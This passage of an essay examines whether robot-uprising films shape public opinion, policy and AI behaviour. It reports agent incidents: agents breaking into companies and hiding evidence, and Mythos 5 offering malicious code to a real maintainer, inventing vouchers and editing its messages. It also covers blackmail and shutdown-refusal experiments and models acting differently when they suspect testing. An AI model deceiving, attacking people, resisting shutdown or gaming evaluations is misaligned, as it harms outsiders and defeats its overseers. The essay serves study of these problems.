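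OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model, delayed its largest planned training run, and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer. That finding is less reassuring about the laboratory than about the public product, because the strongest models are used in the laboratory first.

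The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. This is the difficulty that Peter Turney compared to trusting wolves with sheep. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have. Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' excuses. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to about a week of the agents' activity, though agents had been misusing its systems since May.

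A Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had already written that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That seems fair if she means the agents' skills, because they organised themselves, broke into two companies and worked on hiding the evidence, but it seems too high if she means their aims, since they were only trying to get a pass mark.

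### A real person in a British test

The other July case was smaller but in some ways nastier, because its main target was a person. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces to nine of the model's 43 runs.

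In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise in the intended way and concluded that a stranger's software project was part of the exercise. It offered malicious code to the project. When the maintainer objected, it invented several people to vouch for the code and edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

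Ava in *Ex Machina* also works on the trust of a lonely man, Caleb, but she does it to escape, and Nathan intended her to. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and it did not try to escape from AISI's systems. It was trying to get hidden data that would count as solving the exercise, and the maintainer, unlike Caleb, was not fooled. AISI admits that it set up some runs wrongly, which made the task seem impossible within its limits, but the model also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

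To find out whether this result was a fluke, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises with similar temptations and gave them to eight models (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it held back, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
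|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

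The last column matters as much as the middle one. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, mostly because it didn't think the attack would work. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might go ahead. The results for the newer Claude models are harder to interpret because those models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested.

### Are the models acting out a story?

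A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still argue that they show very little. On this view, a language model has learned from stories how plots usually develop, so when a test presents it with a secret affair and a shutdown at five o'clock, it plays out the next scene as an actor would. The test then shows only that the model can continue a familiar plot. Whether it learned this particular role from fiction is a separate question.

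In one version of the 2025 study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it said it was a test. If the model had been doing what it thought the researchers wanted, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it called tests. But what a model says about its situation is not reliable evidence of what it has concluded.

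The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain as role-play. OpenAI hadn't given the agents a villain's role, and in their reasoning they described Hugging Face as an outside company and the attack as probably unauthorised.

Mythos 5 called the maintainer a "persona" and treated him as part of the exercise, much the same mistake as the computer in *WarGames* makes on a larger scale. This seems to support the sceptic, but telling Mythos 5 the truth did not stop it from attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted it in a simulation from just before the attack and edited its notes to say in up to 16 ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm somebody, but it attacked every time they let it carry on working. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it usually stopped, but it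 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's replays gave similar results. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), an explicit warning beforehand cut Mythos 5's rate to 13%. Once the attack had begun, however, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% if it saw clear evidence that the people were real. Anthropic calls this momentum, because the model took its own progress notes as a sign that it was on the right track.

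Järviniemi and colleagues think that "it's only a simulation" served as an excuse. Mythos 5 argued, for instance, that the maintainer must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which plenty of human programmers have. The researchers found many such bad arguments, and all of them favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. If the model had been honestly confused about what was real, it would sometimes have made the opposite mistake.

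Four other incidents, all in tests of Claude models, are less clear-cut. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to it. Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation as too confident because it had relied on what Claude said it believed. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic replayed the scene, the model usually kept going. In all four cases, Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned task.

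The replays are also simulations, so a sceptic can raise the same objection to them. The objection is strongest for GPT-6 Astra, which correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Its score of 32% may therefore be poor evidence of what it would do to real people. The objection is weaker for Mythos 5, which stated this in fewer than a tenth of its runs and had already attacked the maintainer outside any simulation.

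The objection also applies to good behaviour, since a model that can misbehave because it detects a test can also behave well for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether the newer Claude models attack less because their training has improved them or because they detect when they are being watched. Caleb has the same problem in *Ex Machina*, where he cannot tell whether Ava's behaviour is sincere or a response to being tested.

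## Whether the films change what the public and governments think

All sides of the argument assume that robot-uprising films affect opinion or policy, because far more people have watched *The Terminator* than will ever read an investigation of OpenAI's agents. James Cameron thinks he warned people, Jerry Kaplan blames Hollywood for a fear he considers baseless, and skluug wants researchers to use what audiences already believe.

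It is hard to test whether the films change opinions because researchers can't control which films people grow up watching. Surveys can show a link between what people have watched and what they think, but not that the films caused the opinions. Someone who already distrusts machines may seek out films about them, and someone who loves gadgets may both watch more science fiction and fear robots less. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment that assigns people at random to see different material. But they can only use something short, such as a few pages or a clip, and nearly all participants have already seen some of the films.

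### What people say they learned from films

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Asked where they had learned about AI, 45% mentioned social media, 42% television reports, and 40% films or television shows. Only 13% mentioned using products with AI in them. One American wondered whether nobody else watched films, since "It ALWAYS ends badly". The paper also cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

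People aren't always good judges of where their opinions come from, though, and films alone don't easily explain the differences between countries. When the researchers asked what feelings AI brought to mind, about 30% of Americans and 33% of Canadians gave a worried answer, compared with 11% of Nigerians and 9% of Indians. Yet India has robot-uprising films too. In *Enthiran* (2010), one of the country's biggest hits, a scientist's android turns on him and builds an army of copies. Online panels in India and Nigeria lean towards city dwellers, and Indian panellists are known for giving answers they expect to please. These biases may exaggerate the gap, but they would have to be large to explain all of it.

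The timing of public worry about AI also counts against films as its main cause. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in the summer of 2023 and was still 50% in June 2025. *The Terminator* had been available throughout, whereas ChatGPT came out less than two weeks before the 2022 poll began, so most of the early news about it fell between that poll and the next. AI villains also appeared in cinemas in 2023, in *M3GAN* and a *Mission: Impossible* film, but ChatGPT and the news about it are a much more likely cause of the jump. Films may still have affected how people interpreted that news.

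Worry about losing control of AI is common but not very pressing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about it, with no clear rise over time. In June 2025, pollsters for the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, yet people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

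### The "killer robots" experiment

Campaigners who want to ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons complain that the name scares people with images from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this complaint on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and published the results in 2018. They explain in Good Authority that they used the term "killer robots" in only some versions of the questions. They also asked which hit films and series on a list people had seen. Half the sample answered that question before the ones about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards.

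Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if they had just been thinking about the films.

The first half of that result is only a correlation, since nobody assigned people to be science-fiction fans. The second half is better evidence because the order of the questions was random, so the reminder apparently hardened the fans' opposition. This is about as close as any of these studies comes to showing that a robot film changed opinions. But fans were a small part of the sample, results for small groups are more often flukes, and remembering a film is a much weaker form of exposure than watching one.

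When people explained their opposition to autonomous weapons in their own words, most gave moral and practical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike the weapons mainly because of what they would do. That is probably right, though people whose real reason was a film such as *The Terminator* might be embarrassed to say so. In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that the phrase "killer robots" did not change support for a ban, although it did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign.

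Public support for a weapon depends more on what people are told about its purpose than on its name. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that support rose when he described the weapons as more necessary. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. She wrote that if she had described weapons that "turned on their masters", he would have been the first to object. Even if he had, the experiment would have been useful, because most of these films have that plot.

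### Remembering HAL and remembering WALL-E

In *Great Expectations*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) looked at fear of robots more generally. They recruited 433 people online, mostly young, well educated and female, and all with a European background. Participants said which of 25 robot characters from 16 films and series they remembered, and how good or bad each one was. On these ratings, nine counted as villains, including HAL, two Terminators and the NS-5s from *I, Robot*. Participants then rated statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

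The more villains people knew, the more they expected robots to become a threat. Each extra villain went with a score 0.08 points higher so, other things being equal, someone who knew all nine would score about 0.7 points higher than someone who knew none. That difference isn't trivial, but knowledge of film robots, news reports and contact with real robots together accounted for only about 5% of the differences in people's scores. The average score was 2.6, so the typical participant leaned slightly towards disagreeing that robots would rebel.

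Knowing of fictional robot villains had no clear link with general anxiety about humanlike robots. The best predictor of that anxiety was how much people liked technology, and those who liked it more were less anxious. Horstmann and Krämer say their survey can't establish causes. They also note that they didn't vary the order of the questions, so asking about HAL and the Terminator may have influenced the answers about real robots.

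A 2016 survey of 379 older adults by the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. Those who remembered humanlike robots, or ones they felt sorry for, also had more positive attitudes toward robots.

Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, repeated part of that survey with 410 Americans of all ages. She first asked what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. She then asked people to name up to nine robot characters from memory and showed them a video of a real humanoid robot called Ray. People described robots mostly in terms of tasks, programming and how they compare with humans. Rebellion wasn't among the six main themes. The number of characters people recalled wasn't significantly related to how they described robots or what they thought of Ray.

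This null result is weaker than the sample size suggests. Judging by the statistics Banks reports, those two tests included only 49 people, each of whom had apparently named at least four characters. A comparison among people who all remember several film robots can't show much about those who remember none. In the rest of the study, which included nearly everyone, she found that people who liked and felt sympathy for the robots they remembered were a little more willing to trust Ray and work with it. The Terminator was among the characters who attracted the most sympathy, presumably because of the sequel in which it protects a boy.

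| Study | People | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar and colleagues | 379 older adults | Film robots recalled, and anxiety about robots | More robots, less anxiety |
| Young and Carpenter | 1,000 Americans | Science fiction seen, and views on autonomous weapons | More science fiction, more opposition |
| Horstmann and Krämer | 433 Europeans | Fictional villains known, and expecting robots to become a threat | More villains, more expectation of a threat |
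| Banks | 410 Americans | Robot characters recalled, and ideas of what robots are | No significant link |

All four results can be true. Sundar and Banks counted every robot that people could name, so R2-D2 and WALL-E raised the total as much as HAL did, while Horstmann and Krämer counted villains separately. The researchers also measured different attitudes, such as expecting robots to rebel one day, feeling nervous about having one in the house, and wanting to ban a weapon.

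A keen viewer who has seen everything from *Metropolis* to *M3GAN* could fit every row of the table. She might believe that machines could eventually turn on us, oppose arming them for war, define a robot as a machine that follows a program, and still be fond of her robot vacuum cleaner. If she is also enthusiastic about technology, that may explain her calm better than the films do, since Horstmann and Krämer found that people who liked technology tended to know more about robots, real and fictional.

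### What changes people's minds in an experiment

Fiction can change political attitudes, at least for a short time. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with dystopian stories, including *The Hunger Games*, in which young people fight a cruel government. Afterwards, participants were more willing to say that radical political action could be justified, especially violent action. Violence alone doesn't seem to explain this, because violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films had no similar effect. Jones and Paris found no evidence for the common complaint that dystopias make people lose trust in politics or feel powerless.

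None of those stories is about robots, and their villains are human rulers. The experiments therefore show that a film can shift opinion, but not whether *The Matrix* does. They also suggest that people may learn something other than what critics expect. A viewer of *I, Robot* might become more willing to disobey curfews but no more worried about AI.

Non-fiction about AI does change minds. In a study published in June 2026, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 815 Americans seven or eight pages to read and asked for their views before and after. Most read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, or as a tool. The choice of wording made little or no difference to their opinions, much as calling a weapon a killer robot made little difference in the earlier surveys.

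The other 97 read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet, which contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiments. Their average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale. The researchers calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe.

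The result for loss of control was inconclusive. Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell slightly after the warnings, by 0.14 points, but Hou and colleagues asked different, more extreme questions afterwards, such as whether people might be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell more in all four neutral groups, by 0.29 to 0.75 points. So the warnings may have made people more afraid of losing control than they would otherwise have been, though the researchers didn't test that comparison. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe likewise made people a little more likely to believe in one.

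A few pages of argument and reporting can therefore shift opinions within an hour. However, the participants in these experiments did not watch a film, and the researchers did not check weeks later whether the change had lasted.

People can also believe a warning without wanting to do anything about it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of fifteen rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

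The authors think films are part of the problem. They argue that *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* help people picture a loss of control but leave the impression that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains. That is plausible, but they tested slogans, not films. Their method also ranks themes against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Each theme had only three messages, so wording mattered a lot, and a single line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme. The authors work in advocacy and communications, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children as a way to get laws that would also reduce the larger risks.

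### Reagan asks about *WarGames*

A film can influence policy without moving the public if someone in power watches it. The best-known example is *WarGames*, which President Ronald Reagan saw at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016). A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and a group of congressmen. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the President thought.

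Studies and memos followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on protecting the government's computers and communications. The evidence that the film started this review is good, because Reagan asked a specific question taken from the plot and an official answered it.

The directive might have been issued even without the film. President Carter had issued one on protecting government communications in 1977, and the Pentagon had set up a computer security centre in 1981. In the summer of 1983, teenagers in Milwaukee made the news by breaking into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film probably brought the directive forward and got it the President's attention, but officials were already working on the problem.

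The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, about the weakness. Ware had been warning about insecure military computers since 1967, sixteen years before the film brought his concern to a president. He told the writers that a supposedly closed system might well have a way in, because officers wanted to work from home at weekends.

But Reagan asked about the boy breaking into the computer, and the directive dealt with that. NSDD-145 didn't address the more frightening mistake in *WarGames*, which is that the generals have let a machine control the missiles. The case is good evidence that films can influence governments, though not that governments heed warnings about machines. The directive also gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a large role in protecting civilian computers. Congress objected and in 1987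 passed a law that gave much of that work to a civilian agency.

### General Selva's "Terminator conundrum"

In 2016 General Paul Selva, the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" to describe his worry about AI-guided machines that could kill people. "How are we going to know what is in [its] mind?" he asked, in remarks quoted by Reynolds (2023). Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defence, referred to the same film. He asked how America should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines make decisions faster, even if they are bad ones.

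This is excellent evidence that the film gave officials a vocabulary, but there is next to no evidence that it changed a decision. The Pentagon's November 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, issued more than three years before Selva's remarks, already required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Selva and Work also took different lessons from the same robot. Selva worried about letting a machine kill, while Work worried about falling behind if somebody else did.

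Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, gives the film more credit. ICDS (2018), an Estonian research centre, quotes him as saying he is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons". He wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all if Cameron had never made the films. Scharre is well placed to judge what people in the debate talk about, but that experience cannot show what they would fear without the films. Young and Carpenter's results suggest that most Americans would dislike the weapons anyway.

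Reynolds thinks talk of Terminators can do damage by drawing attention to future superintelligent machines and away from the duller jobs armed forces already use AI for, such as sorting intelligence and helping to choose targets. It can also encourage an arms race, since nobody wants to face an enemy's Terminators without having their own. Cameron has warned against this kind of race, though his film may be contributing to it.

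### Biden watches *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* at Camp David, a film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine by tricking its crew. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". News stories soon linked the film to the order.

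The evidence here is weak, because work on AI policy was well under way before Biden could have seen the film, which came out in July 2023. The White House had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022, and Biden had dropped in on a meeting with the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. Less than two weeks after the film's release, seven companies announced voluntary safety commitments they had negotiated with the government.

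Reed also mentioned other things that had alarmed the President, including fake pictures of him and his dog, and software that could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. These are more closely related to the order's sections on labelling AI-made material than the film's sunken submarine is. The order also required companies building the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. A film about a rogue AI might make a president more willing to sign such a requirement, but AI researchers had been asking for similar measures for months. Reagan's question led to an inquiry and an answer, but no one has shown that seeing the film affected Biden's policy.

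Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. Some of what it started survived, including a government institute for testing AI, which the new administration renamed and told to concentrate on standards and innovation. If *Mission: Impossible* did influence American policy, the effect was easy to undo.

### When science fiction gets in the way

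Both sides in the debate over autonomous weapons have found that sounding like science fiction can make them harder to believe. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against the weapons and observed them at campaign events. She found that science fiction could hinder their cause as well as help it. Campaigners already struggle to get a hearing when they ask diplomats to ban a weapon that hardly exists yet, and a comparison with *The Terminator* makes it easy for the diplomats to laugh at the idea.

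Journalists and independent bloggers do most of the science-fiction framing, according to Carpenter's *Friday Nerd Blegging*. But the campaign has sometimes joined in. When a remake of *RoboCop* came out in 2014, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Carpenter also thought the silliness was useful. When people who disagree bitterly about killing share a joke about robots, it calms the argument a little and reminds them that they belong to the same slightly nerdy crowd.

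Interviews and observation can show how people whose job is to change policy choose their words, which surveys of the public miss, but they can't measure how many diplomats the films put off or won over. Military officials have the same difficulty as the campaigners. Reynolds quotes John Shanahan, an American general who wanted Congress to take military AI seriously because he thought the armed forces needed it. "We have to have people believe it's real and not just science fiction," he said.

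## Whether stories of rebellious machines help to produce them

Robot-uprising films such as James Cameron's The Terminator may contribute a little to the behaviour they warn about. Language models learn from text that includes novels about rebellious computers, film scripts and decades of argument about both. Some researchers suspect that models misbehave partly because they have learned from this text that AI misbehaves, an idea they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

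### How a story could become behaviour

The hypothesis requires only that a model learned in pretraining how characters usually behave. The model doesn't have to admire HAL or think that *2001* really happened. A butler in a detective novel is usually polite, and a computer in a thriller that discovers a plan to switch it off usually tries to stop it. A newly pretrained model will tend to continue either story in the usual way.

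The company then trains the model to behave like a particular character, a helpful assistant. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the AI researchers Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. This lets us describe its behaviour in everyday words without supposing that it has a human mind.

But the later training can cover only some situations. Suppose it consists almost entirely of conversations in which the assistant refuses to help with a bomb or admits that it doesn't know something. The company then gives the model an email account and a job, and the model reads that an executive is about to shut it down. This situation resembles many stories but none of the training conversations, so according to the hypothesis, the model acts as AIs do in those stories.

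A model can act out a description it was trained on. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on statements that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When the researchers told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Blackmail is more complicated than speaking German, so the experiment makes it plausible that stories of rebellious machines help to produce them, but doesn't confirm it.

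### From HAL to Alex Turner and Dario Amodei

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gave an early sign of a link with fiction. Its method estimates which training passages did most to make a particular answer likely. The researchers told a model that their experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It refused and said that it enjoyed living and learning. The passages that most influenced this answer were mostly science fiction. In one, from a sequel to *2001*, HAL says it enjoys working with human beings while a crewman keeps his hand near the cutoff switch.

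HAL isn't attacking anyone in that scene. If the estimate is right, a model can learn to resist shutdown from stories about a lonely, likeable machine as well as a murderous one, so removing only the villains from its training data wouldn't be enough to prevent this. The same method traced some other answers to articles about the risks of AI.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, set out the general worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He notes that the misconduct people find in models often looks suspiciously like what others had predicted online. He told the publication Transformer that the predictions may have been right, that researchers may look only for what they expect, or that the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour. He called this last idea "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real.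 His point about what researchers look for deserves some weight, because films such as *2001* may also influence the people who design blackmail tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers of AI, that stories about AIs rebelling could shape a model's expectations of its own behaviour and so lead it to rebel. In a section headed with HAL's line "I'm sorry, Dave", he lists this among several strange possibilities. A model might also decide that people deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat the other players.

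Amodei thinks that pretraining gives a model a wide range of humanlike characters and that later training mostly selects among them. A model could therefore seek power because it has the personality of someone who enjoys being an "evil mastermind". Better stories might improve a model's character, but they wouldn't address the coffee-robot argument, because staying switched on would still be useful. Amodei considers misalignment a real risk but rejects the claim that it is inevitable.

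### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed an executive who was about to shut it down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes in *Teaching Claude Why*, their study for Anthropic. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that Claude went back to what it had learned in pretraining.

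They concluded that the gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but in the blackmail test Claude worked by itself with an email account.

Kutasov and colleagues bring in science fiction only to explain what Claude went back to. They think it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. That is a reasonable guess, but they don't report tracing the behaviour to particular stories.

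Their most direct evidence comes from a test in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. The researchers think that a different name detaches the model from the character that safety training gave it. That seems right, but it doesn't explain where the other character came from. Under another name, the model might be behaving like HAL or like an unscrupulous employee in an office thriller.

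Kutasov and colleagues then tried to give the model better expectations. They had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains the values it wants Claude to have. Training on these stories reduced misconduct in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a later set of about 12,000 stories, the AIs also had good "mental health", meaning they set boundaries, dealt sensibly with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. When the researchers combined many documents about the constitution with stories of well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They don't know whether the psychological details mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

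The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that bad stories caused the blackmail, because the researchers added good stories and left the bad ones in place. To test that, they would have had to pretrain a similar model without the bad stories and see whether it still blackmailed anyone.

Some arithmetic shows why a successful remedy doesn't identify the cause. Suppose that safety training covers a share *c* of the situations a model meets. The model misbehaves in a fraction *a* of those situations and a fraction *b* of the rest. Its overall rate of misconduct is then

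*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

If, to use invented numbers, *c* is 80%, *a* is 1% and *b* is 50%, the model misbehaves 10.8% of the time. Good stories that halved *b* would reduce this to 5.8%. Extending the safety training to 90% of situations, without adding any stories, would reduce it to 5.9%. The success of either remedy would not show whether the original 50% came from *The Terminator*.

Anthropic found that it could remove most of the misbehavior without using stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across three tests. Training it on examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only lowered this to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced a moral dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, worked at least as well.

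The case against the other two causes is weaker than the case for gaps. Kutasov and colleagues found that misconduct kept falling during later reward-based training, and inferred that such training hadn't caused it. But the run they describe used tasks chosen to target harmlessness. We would expect those tasks to reduce misconduct, so we can't infer much from this run about the effects of training a model to write code.

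Anthropic simplified this explanation in a public statement on X, saying it believed the "original source" of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). The headlines went further, including The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). Neither headline mentions the company's own safety training, which the technical post gives as the main cause.

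The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for misconduct on these tests. Haiku 4.5's score means little, because Anthropic had trained it on very similar scenarios. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 this way, but that model still misbehaved more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios.

### Changing what a model reads

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed text about AI before pretraining, which Anthropic had not done. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile references to intelligent machines such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which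 made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. They were written as research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film plot summaries, among other forms.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. One set of scenarios came from articles and podcasts, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The other set came from textbooks, and no invented documents matched it. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

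| What the model learned from | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis so far. Removing discussion of AI made the models choose the bad action less often on both sets of questions. But the filter removed news, safety research and fiction together, about 9% of the pretraining text, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing stories about machines like HAL.

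The documents about bad AIs had surprisingly little effect. They raised the first figure by six points and didn't change the second. A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the bad one half the time, so even the 51% looks more like random choice than a preference for rebellion. Perhaps ordinary web text already contained so many bad AIs that a few million more made little difference.

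The good documents had a much larger effect than the filter. In many of them, an AI considers doing something harmful and decides against it. The filtered model's training data contained hardly any examples of an AI in that position, so the model had less to draw on when a scenario put it there. A story in which HAL considers killing the crew and then opens the door might therefore teach a model more than removing HAL from its training data.

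Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. The model trained on documents about good AIs still did best. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it took the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. If so, more stories about evil machines could sometimes be useful, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis. But adding bad documents near the end of pretraining could leave a lasting increase in misconduct.

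These models answered multiple-choice questions and were too weak to do long tasks with tools. Training each one took about 20,000 hours on a powerful chip, so the researchers did not train several of each kind to see how much the results varied by chance. They also didn't use the newer training methods that reward a model for solving hard problems. Their experiment shows that training a small model on text about AI can change its answers about what an AI should do. Nobody yet knows whether the same text would make a large model attack somebody.

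### Is it fair to blame the novelists?

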